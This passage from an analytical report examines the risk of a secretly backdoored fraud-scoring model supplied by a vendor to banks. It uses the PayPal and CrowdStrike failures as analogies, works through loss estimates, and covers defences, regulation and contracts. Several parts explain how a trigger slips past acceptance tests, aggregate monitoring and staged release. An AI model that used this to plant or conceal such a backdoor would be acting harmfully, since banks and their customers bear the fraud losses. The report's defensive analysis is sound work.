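
PayPal's own loss was far smaller. Its finance chief said in the *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the disruption took 1.5 percentage points off the quarter's growth in transaction margin, the money PayPal keeps from payments after their direct costs. Most of that was money set aside to cover transaction losses. PayPal expected a margin of about $15.5 billion for the year, so 1.5 points of one quarter's growth is roughly $50 million, or about half a per cent of the reported €10 billion.

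The disruption continued after the filter was restored. By the Wednesday, Germany's savings banks said PayPal payments were running normally, according to BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'*. But that Friday the retailer Otto was still refusing PayPal, and the savings banks' payment processor was checking payments by hand to avoid booking any twice, according to heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*. Customers were still receiving notices about rejected debits the following week, as heise online's *Paypal problems still not over* reported.

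### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's security software is also called Falcon but is unrelated to FICO's product. The company released a small update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and corrected it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that copies sent out in those 78 minutes crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices.

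The CrowdStrike update required the software to read 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when it tried to read the missing one. The mismatch had been in the product since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had found it because the company's tests and first few updates accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never read that field. An acceptance test misses a backdoor for much the same reason, because none of the test payments contains the values that trigger it.

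A CrowdStrike fault in July 2024 caused emergency phone lines to fail, airlines to cancel or delay thousands of flights, and hospitals to postpone procedures (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). CrowdStrike corrected the fault in little more than an hour, and about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the fault. Financial firms fared fairly well, and the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, found "minimal consumer harm" among the firms it supervises (*CrowdStrike outage*).

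Both accidents spread widely because many organisations depended on one supplier, as many banks do for fraud scores. But a crash is obvious immediately, and PayPal's filter let so much through that the banks noticed within three days. A backdoor would let through only the payments the attacker chose, so it would probably cause less harm each day and last longer.

### An estimate for one vendor

The bank in the acceptance-test example handles 10 million payments a day, and thieves put through 300 triggered frauds. Suppose that each is worth $400. If $n$ is the number of triggered frauds per bank per day, $v$ the value of each, $d$ the number of days before the bank stops them, $c$ the number of banks affected, and $r$ the share that other controls block, the total loss is

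$$L = n \times v \times d \times c \times (1-r).$$

The table gives four illustrations. The inputs are invented, and none of the totals is a forecast.

| Case | Share blocked by other controls | Days | Banks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bank, no other controls | 0 | 30 | 1 | $3.6 million |
| Fifty banks, no other controls | 0 | 30 | 50 | $180 million |
| Fifty banks, independent rules and early discovery | Half | 10 | 50 | $30 million |
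| Fifty banks, discovery as slow as for SolarWinds Orion | 0 | 240 | 50 | $1.44 billion |

The loss is proportional to the number of frauds, their value, the number of days and the number of banks. The number of days matters most, because it could plausibly range from a few days to many months and because the banks can do a good deal to reduce it. With 50 banks, each extra day adds $6 million to the loss.

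The estimate in the last row is probably too high, because it requires 15,000 successful frauds a day for eight months and a steady supply of stolen cards from all 50 banks. Customers would also be disputing payments throughout. If the thieves stole faster, the bank would notice sooner. With 3,000 triggered frauds a day instead of 300, the bank's recall would fall from 70 to 54 per cent, too large a drop to mistake for ordinary variation.

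Even $180 million is small compared with ordinary fraud losses. The example bank already misses 3,000 frauds a day, which at $400 each cost $36 million a month, so the backdoor adds a tenth to its losses. A bank can also recover some disputed card payments from the shops, which would spread the cost without reducing it. Under these assumptions, the losses from card payments would not be catastrophic.

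A single fraudulent bank transfer of $1 million costs as much as eight days of the card fraud in the example. If a bank uses the same vendor's score to decide whether to release large transfers, a thief might need the trigger to work only once or twice, and the bank would have no pattern of small losses to discover.

An attacker who wanted disruption could instead make the model give every payment a high score. The example bank would then decline more than 400,000 payments an hour. If the bank took two hours to switch the model off, it would decline about 830,000 payments, and 50 such banks would decline about 42 million. Many customers would try again later or use another card, but the second card might come from a bank that uses the same vendor. Staff would notice within minutes, so the damage would depend mainly on how quickly they could restore a working system. PayPal's experience suggests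 that sorting out the accounts could take another week or more.

### Trying the new model on live payments

A bank can run a new model in shadow mode, which means running it alongside the old one for a few weeks while only the old one makes decisions. This takes roughly twice the computing power, plus staff time to study the disagreements, and it catches crashes and erratic scores before they affect customers. It is weaker against a backdoor, because thieves gain nothing by using the trigger during the trial and can wait until the new model takes over.

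The bank could also find the backdoor sooner by keeping the old model running after the switch. The old model never learned the trigger, so it should still flag about 70 per cent of the triggered frauds, or 210 a day, while the new one passes them all. Suppose the old model flags 50,000 payments a day and the new one passes 2,500 of them for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The backdoor would raise that number to 2,710. If analysts examined a random 100 of these payments each day, about eight would be triggered frauds, and within a few days the analysts would begin to see the same odd combination of values. The bank could then discover the backdoor in ten days or fewer instead of 30, without waiting for chargebacks. This fails if the old model contains the same backdoor, and it becomes less useful as the old model ages.

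Staged release limits how many payments or customers a bad update can reach. The supplier or the bank gives the new version a small share of traffic, watches the results, and then widens the release or withdraws it. CrowdStrike introduced staged release for the type of update that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. Each update of that type now has to pass an initial trial and then move through successively larger groups of machines, with a waiting period at each step. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July update to one machine in a hundred and stopped there, about 85,000 computers would have crashed.

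A bank that releases a new fraud model in stages should divide the traffic by card, so that one customer's payments all go to the same model. With 1 per cent of cards on the new version, only about three of the 300 triggered frauds a day would reach it. That keeps losses very low, but three frauds a day are far too few to reveal a backdoor, and the chargebacks may not arrive until the bank has moved every card to the new version. Staged release therefore protects very well against accidents and sabotage but delays a thief only briefly. A vendor can also stage a release across its clients, though one bank then has to take the new version before the others.

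### Rules, limits and a second model

Rules outside the model stop some of the frauds that trigger the backdoor, and spending limits reduce the value of the rest. For example, a bank might require app confirmation for any payment above $200 to a shop the card has never paid. A thief could split $400 into two payments, but a second rule could count the card's payments to new shops within an hour.

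Such rules work only if they ignore the fraud score. Many banks spare customers the extra confirmation when the model rates a payment as safe, so a backdoored model that approves a fraudulent payment would also switch off the confirmation. The rules also need to run somewhere the vendor cannot change them. If one company supplies both the model and the rules engine, an intruder there might be able to read a client's limits and plan payments just below them. The assumption that rules stop half the frauds is therefore a guess, and it could easily overstate their effect.

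These limits inconvenience honest customers. If one payment in 50 exceeds the limit, the example bank will ask for 200,000 confirmations a day, and some customers will abandon their payments. A bank could reasonably set loose limits for small card payments and strict ones for large transfers, where a single failure is expensive.

KPMG lists rules that the banks lacked during the PayPal failure, such as alerts for a sudden jump in one sender's volume and for implausibly large consumer debits. It also recommends duplicating critical checks so that a backup takes over when one fails. None of the missing rules required machine learning. A rule that held any consumer debit above €1 million would have stopped the largest payments, even at a weekend.

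A second model from another supplier gives broader protection because it can catch frauds that nobody has thought to write a rule for. If it flags 60 per cent of the triggered frauds, one bank's monthly loss falls from $3.6 million to $1.44 million. The bank pays for another licence and a little extra processing time, and its analysts have more alerts to review. Two models that each flag 50,000 payments a day, with 30,000 in common, produce 70,000 alerts, which is 40 per cent more work for analysts than one model creates.

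A cheaper arrangement uses the second model only as a check. Kiledjian suggests in *Outsourced Intelligence* that systematic disagreement between independent models on the same input can be an early sign of compromise. The bank could then investigate a sample of disagreements and leave its normal alerts unchanged. The suppliers need to be independent in practice, because if both train on the same pool of data or install the same compromised library, both models could contain the same flaw.

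### Looking in the right place for losses

Kiledjian also advises companies to record their normal approval rates, rejection patterns and spread of scores, and to decide in advance how large a change should trigger an investigation. This would quickly expose a model that had started to decline everything, but not 300 bad approvals among 10 million payments.

A bank can spot a small attack more easily if it divides its figures into segments, such as types of shop, countries or age of account. Suppose the trigger includes one type of shop, where the bank normally sees 100 frauds a day and catches 70. The 300 triggered frauds would cut recall in that segment from 70 to 17.5 per cent, while overall recall would fall by only two points. But watching more segments produces more false alarms. A bank that watches 1,000 segments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on any day, will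 get about one a day. A trigger spread over many types of shop would also be harder to spot this way.

Measuring recall requires confirmed fraud, which comes late. The bank can use customers' reports of payments they do not recognise, since these usually arrive before formal chargebacks. Phoning customers about a random sample of approved payments would not help, because the expected number of triggered frauds in a sample of 1,000 is 0.03. It would be much more useful to call about payments that the old model or a second supplier's model flags as suspicious.

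Somebody also has to read the alerts. The PayPal failure lasted as long as it did partly because it began on a Friday evening, and a thief could deliberately start at a time like that.

### Hostile code and crashes

Two other controls do not change the loss estimate, because they protect the bank against malicious code and crashes, and a backdoor can work without either.

The bank can insist on a model format that holds only data. XGBoost, for instance, can save its trees as JSON, a plain text format. The bank's own software reads the tests and numbers in the file without running any instructions from it. This takes little work for standard trees, but a vendor with an unusual model may have to convert it and check that the scores still match. A flaw in the program that reads the file could still let an attacker in. The code that computes the features is also still a program, so the bank has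 to trust it or confine it.

Isolating the scoring server limits the damage malicious code can do. The server needs to receive a payment's details and return a number, which it can do without internet access, staff passwords or permission to change customer records. Malicious code there would have little to steal and no easy way to send it out. However, engineers have to bring in updates through a controlled route, and the vendor can no longer log in to fix problems.

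Isolation also limits crashes. CrowdStrike's sensor ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so its fault crashed the whole computer. If a fraud model runs on a separate server, the payment system can stop waiting after a fraction of a second and continue without a score. The bank must decide in advance what to do with unscored payments. Approving them all would let fraud through, as in the PayPal incident, while declining them all would stop customers from shopping. A sensible compromise is to approve small payments that pass the rules and hold large ones.

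### Returning to an earlier version

Once a bank suspects a model, it needs to replace it within minutes. It can do so if it keeps the previous version installed with its feature code and settings, and if staff have practised the switch. The main burden is keeping the older system working, since a change to the card profiles could leave the old model unable to read them.

CrowdStrike's recovery took days because the faulty update disabled the machines that needed the correction. A backdoored model does not crash anything, so switching back to an earlier version should be much easier. At the example bank, each day saved is worth $120,000. But it is hard to know how far back to go, because the previous version may have the same backdoor. The bank should therefore keep several versions, along with a fallback that does not come from the vendor, such as its own rules or a simple model trained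 on its own records.

### When the vendor hosts the model

A client of a hosted service loses direct control of the model but keeps control of what it does with the score.

| Control | What a client of a hosted service can do |
|---|---|
| Old and new models side by side | Ask the vendor to return both scores; it cannot do this alone |
| Release to a small share of traffic | Ask for staged releases and advance notice |
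| Rules and spending limits | Run them on its own systems |
| Second model | Buy or build one and send it the same payments |
| Monitoring | Keep its own log of every score and match it with confirmed fraud |
| Safe file formats | Nothing to do, as no model file arrives |
| Isolation | Send only the data the service needs, and treat the reply as a number |
| Return to an earlier version | Ask the vendor, or switch to its own rules or second model |

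A hosted client can therefore still make full use of rules, a second model and monitoring, which together affect both the share of frauds that succeed and the number of days. The other controls depend on the contract. The FCA found that during the CrowdStrike outage, firms whose contracts clearly set out each side's responsibilities got information from suppliers more effectively. A hosted client could ask for the model's version number with every score, so that it at least knows when the model has changed.

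### Does caution let new fraud through?

Fraud teams have a strong objection to slow updates, because a bank that waits weeks to install each new model leaves its customers exposed to fraud the vendor already knows how to stop.

Suppose the example bank's new model catches 72 per cent of frauds and its old one catches 70. Each day the bank delays the update, it misses 200 frauds that the new model would have caught, at a cost of $80,000. A two-week delay therefore costs $1.12 million, while the backdoor would cost $3.6 million. Even if waiting always revealed a backdoor, the delay would pay for itself only if nearly one update in three contained one. Nobody thinks backdoors are that common, so a long delay for every update is a poor defence at a bank like this.

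For the first few weeks, the bank can run the old and new models together and treat a payment as suspicious if either one flags it. The new model can then add alerts for new kinds of fraud from the first day, but it cannot cancel an alert from the old one. A backdoor that lowers the new model's scores therefore doesn't help a thief with payments that the old model would have caught. The drawback is extra false alarms, because the old model still flags some honest payments that the new model has learned to recognise as safe. Once the chargebacks for that period have arrived and the cases where the models disagreed look harmless, the bank can let the new model decide alone.

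Very urgent changes can go into the bank's own rules, but CrowdStrike's experience shows the danger of letting a fast route skip the checks. The update that crashed 8.5 million machines was one of the small ones the company sent out several times a day to keep up with new attacks. Afterwards, the company gave customers more control over when and where to install these updates. A bank can check a new fraud rule by running it for an hour without blocking anything, while staff count how many legitimate payments it would have stopped.

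How long a bank should trial a new model depends on how quickly the old one gets worse. The bank can measure this by scoring this month's confirmed frauds with last quarter's version. If recall has barely fallen, the bank can run a longer trial. If it has fallen by ten points, the bank should start using the new model's alerts immediately and keep the old model only as a check.

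## Who is obliged to check the model?

In the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, a bank is responsible for the fraud model it uses, even if a vendor built it and keeps its contents secret. The bank's duties mostly concern how it chooses, monitors and replaces suppliers. None of the main rules requires anyone to search a fraud model for a hidden trigger.

### What must an EU bank do about its vendor?

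The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies. It governs their use of information and communications technology (ICT), which includes hosted fraud scoring and, normally, installed software that a vendor keeps updating. A firm that buys such a service remains "fully responsible" for meeting its own legal obligations. Before signing a contract, it must investigate the supplier and consider how hard the supplier would be to replace.

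Stricter terms apply when the service supports a "critical or important function", as a score that decides card payments probably does. The contract must then give the bank "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The two sides can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights, and a fraud vendor could invoke this exception because its training data include other banks' records. For technically complex services, the bank must also ensure that its auditors have suitable skills, which for a fraud model should include an understanding of decision trees as well as data centres.

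DORA requires banks to test changes to their systems before adopting them, and to test every system behind a critical function at least once a year. The suggested methods include vulnerability scans, performance tests and, where feasible, reviews of source code. A bank could do all of these and still install a backdoored model, because these methods are designed to find faulty programs or poor performance.

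Threat-led penetration testing is more promising. Firms chosen by their supervisors must have testers imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years. A vendor must take part if the test covers its service, and several clients can share one test. The testers could try to replace a file in the vendor's model store with a harmlessly altered copy and see whether anyone noticed. That would test the vendor's defences, but it would not show whether the current model already contained a backdoor.

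Banks must report major incidents to their supervisor. Under a supplementary regulation, an incident that affects a critical service counts as major if, for example, it lasts more than 24 hours and costs the bank more than €100,000. The example bank loses $120,000 a day to triggered frauds, so it would pass both thresholds within about two days, but it cannot report the incident if it has mistaken it for ordinary fraud.

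The official statistics have the same weakness, because they would include a backdoor only after somebody had recognised it. The first annual report on incidents under DORA traced a third of ICT failures to third parties, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

### Do supervisors oversee any fraud vendor directly?

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical and oversee it themselves. They can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. As a last resort, financial firms may have to stop using the supplier, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

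ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 critical providers, but not FICO, Feedzai, Featurespace or NICE. Some companies on the list, such as IBM and Fidelity National Information Services, sell fraud detection among other services. Capgemini, the reserve supplier of the digital euro's fraud service, is also listed. The list does not specify which services made each company critical.

The authorities consider how many financial firms use a supplier, how important those firms are, whether they rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. A large fraud vendor might rank highly on all four. But the first criterion concerns the effect of a large-scale failure to provide the service. A fraud vendor may seem less critical than a cloud provider by that measure, because a bank can use its own rules for a while without a fraud score. A backdoor causes a different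 kind of failure, in which the service keeps running but gives some wrong answers.

The law also exempts financial firms that supply other financial firms, and suppliers already under certain central-bank oversight. These exemptions could complicate designating a vendor such as Featurespace, which Visa owns. A supplier that is not on the list can still apply to join it.

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers were also likely to qualify for designation in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They gave no timetable, and the examples in the report were Anthropic and OpenAI, not fraud vendors.

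Designation could also make it harder for clients to secure audit rights and exit terms. The law firm TLT warns in *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* that suppliers may resist these terms by arguing that regulators are already watching them. TLT stresses that clients remain accountable either way.

### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and model poisoning. High-risk systems include AI that assesses whether a person is creditworthy, but the Act makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. A vendor whose model only detects payment fraud therefore does not have this duty. If the vendor also sold the model's score for deciding who gets a loan, the exception would probably not cover that use.

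Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, to the relief of banks. The delay does not affect a fraud model outside the high-risk category.

The Cyber Resilience Act is more useful against this attack. It applies to digital products sold in the EU, including software that a bank installs and development kits for mobile apps. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents that affect their products, including those already on the market. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users.

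An incident counts as severe if it could damage a product's ability to protect the integrity of important data or functions. A break-in that altered a fraud model would fit this description well, even if the intruder added no malicious code. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also protect programs and data against unauthorised changes, distribute updates securely and keep a software bill of materials.

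The Act does not cover purely hosted services, where clients can see least. Many hosted vendors instead fall under NIS2, an EU directive that requires medium-sized and large cloud providers, among others, to report significant incidents to the authorities and, where appropriate, to their customers. Under either law, a vendor can report a break-in only after discovering it.

### United States

For 15 years, US banks followed a supervisory letter called SR 11-7 to manage model risk. The three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a typical fraud model. It does not cover a bank's hand-written fraud rules.

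The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for the bank, or an outside party, to validate a vendor's model even if the vendor withholds its code, data or method. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, then compare its results with actual outcomes. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start using the model earlier if it adds controls, such as limits on the model's use. This exception suits fraud teams, which often need updates quickly.

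SR 11-7 was more specific about models a bank cannot inspect. It advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on benchmarking against other models, and to plan for losing the vendor's model. The vendor section of the 2026 text omits all of this advice, although the agencies mention benchmarking elsewhere as one way to assess a model. The omission is unfortunate because benchmarking is one of the few tests that might expose a backdoor.

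The guidance also places only a weak obligation on banks. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also plan to request information on AI models, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026), so more specific advice may follow.

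Under the agencies' broader 2023 guidance on third parties, a bank that cannot get the information it wants from a supplier should record what is missing, understand the resulting risk and look for other ways to reduce it. For a fraud model the bank cannot inspect, those could include a second model or tighter spending limits.

Under one binding US rule, a company that provides certain services to banks must notify them as soon as possible after a computer-security incident that materially disrupts or degrades those services for four hours or more, or is likely to. An altered model that declined every payment would clearly qualify, but a vendor could argue that a model that wrongly approves 300 payments out of 10 million has not materially degraded the service.

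### United Kingdom

The UK has its own regime for directly supervising critical suppliers. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, are Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. None of them is a fraud specialist, though the Treasury can add other suppliers. Financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, as they do in the EU.

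The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of UK banks, introduced five principles for managing model risk in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, and they cover all of those banks' models, including those they buy. For a bought model, the bank should satisfy itself that the vendor validated the model to the bank's own standard, check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and monitor the model against the bank's own results.

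This test is more demanding than the American one, because a bank cannot easily judge a vendor's validation without seeing how the vendor did it. If the vendor refused to share the evidence, that would be a problem for the bank. But the PRA's principles, like the US guidance, deal mainly with models that are poorly built or badly used. An intruder could still replace a model the day after the vendor had validated it thoroughly.

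### What do the cyber-security agencies recommend?

The most practical official advice comes from security agencies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026, with the support of agencies from seven other countries, including the UK and the US. New Zealand's NCSC published an edition of it as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The guidance is voluntary, but it explicitly covers backdoors and gives buyers questions to ask vendors, such as how they ensure that nobody has maliciously modified their model.

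The agencies advise buyers to:

- check hashes and digital signatures when they receive a model
- keep a register of approved versions, and verify and test each new one before use
- require a bill of materials for the AI system as well as for its software
- choose file formats that cannot run code
- compare models trained on different data
- monitor inputs and outputs for oddities that might indicate a backdoor
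- write incident reporting, audit rights and security duties into contracts.

They also warn that a comparison is worthless if an attacker has tampered with the reference data. A bank that tests updates on past payments should therefore keep its own copy of those payments and their outcomes where the vendor cannot access it.

Some of the advice, such as rebuilding or pruning a model, suits developers better than buyers. Comparing separately trained models is probably the most valuable step for a bank, but the agencies admit that it may cost too much for lower-risk uses.

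### Who pays for the missed fraud?

In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss. In the UK, banks must also refund many customers who were tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost. The bank owes these refunds whether its model was backdoored or just inaccurate.

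A fraud score can also affect who bears the loss. EU rules let payment firms skip the usual two-step confirmation for some online payments up to €500 if a real-time risk analysis rates them as safe and the firm's overall fraud rate is low. A backdoored score could help a thief avoid the confirmation. The customer would then normally owe nothing, and the loss would fall on the customer's bank or on the merchant's side, depending on which skipped the confirmation.

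Businesses have less protection than consumers. In the US, a company may have to bear the loss from a fraudulent wire transfer if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to. If that procedure relied on a score from a backdoored model, a court might have to decide whether the procedure was still reasonable.

Whether the bank can recover its losses from the vendor depends mostly on their contract. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. Suppose the example bank pays its vendor $2 million a year, the contract caps liability at that amount, and triggered frauds cost the bank $3.6 million in a month. The vendor could point out that a clean model catches only 70 per cent of frauds, so 90 of the 300 triggered frauds a day would have succeeded anyway. That reduces the claim to $2.52 million, and the cap reduces it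 to $2 million. If 50 banks made the same claim, the vendor would owe $100 million, which it might not have. A higher cap would therefore help little unless the vendor also had enough insurance or capital to pay.

The EU's new product-liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They will not help the bank, because only individuals can claim under them and they do not cover purely financial losses.

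### What can a contract add?

DORA sets many requirements for contracts covering critical services, but they suit outages and data breaches better than a secretly altered model. The vendor must report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels. A backdoored model could meet every target for speed, availability and accuracy, so a vendor might decide it had nothing to report.

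| Subject | What DORA requires for critical services | What a bank could add |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Report developments that might materially affect the service | Report any unauthorised ability to change training data, models, feature code or signing systems, even if no alteration has come to light |
| Integrity | Terms on the authenticity and integrity of data | Sign every release, state which files the signature covers and when the vendor applies it, and supply a provenance record |
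| Audit | Access, inspection and audit | Give an outside examiner a readable model and the means to test it |
| Help after an incident | Assistance, free or at a price set in advance | Keep old versions, and score the same payments with each |
| Leaving | An exit plan and a transition period | Allow a return to an earlier version at short notice |
| Losses | No rule on how to divide them | Set a separate, higher liability cap for tampering, backed by insurance |

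The notice clause is probably the most valuable. Kiledjian is right that vendors should have to report tampering, but if the clause covers only confirmed tampering, clients could wait months for an investigation to finish. A duty to report unauthorised write access would apply much earlier. If IDScan.net had sold fraud models, that duty would also have forced it to tell clients whether the intruders could change data as well as copy it.

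Audit rights are harder to obtain. TLT lists them, along with controls on subcontractors and exit terms, among the most contentious parts of a contract, particularly with suppliers that offer every client the same service. Banks could reduce the burden by jointly appointing one examiner, which DORA allows. The examiner could keep the vendor's trade secrets confidential and report only the findings.

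A small bank that gets its scores through a payment network can ask the network to pass on notices and audit findings, but the bank depends on the terms the network has negotiated.

### Should the law go further?

The strongest case for new law is for requiring vendors to notify clients of break-ins. The vendor may be the only party able to discover a break-in, and its clients can do little until they know. If a warning let the example bank stop the fraud after 10 days instead of 30, it would save $2.4 million. Opponents could reasonably object that most intruders never touch a model, that early notices would cause false alarms, and that a leaked notice might warn the intruder. Limiting the duty to cases of unauthorised write access would answer much of the first two objections. A false alarm also need not be expensive, because a bank can run the old and new versions together while the vendor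 investigates. Allowing a short delay at the request of the police would address the risk of warning the intruder.

The case for directly supervising the largest fraud vendors is weaker. Direct supervision would let one expert team inspect a release pipeline for hundreds of banks, including small ones that could never obtain an audit. But supervisors have limited staff, and a failure at a major cloud provider would probably do more harm than the card losses estimated for a backdoor. The case would be stronger if many banks came to use one vendor's score to decide large transfers, or if the digital euro made a single fraud service unavoidable.

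Removing the AI Act's exception for fraud detection would give vendors an explicit duty to guard against poisoning. It would also subject models that vendors must update quickly to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including documentation and fresh assessments after substantial changes. A narrower rule on the security of training data and releases would address the same danger with less burden on vendors.

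A mandatory backdoor scan would be premature because existing detectors are poorly suited to fraud models. A backdoored model could pass the scan and give clients false confidence. Supervisors could instead ask banks to compare each update with the previous version for a few weeks. US agencies could add this to their guidance without new legislation, since this comparison is a form of the benchmarking they recommended in 2011.
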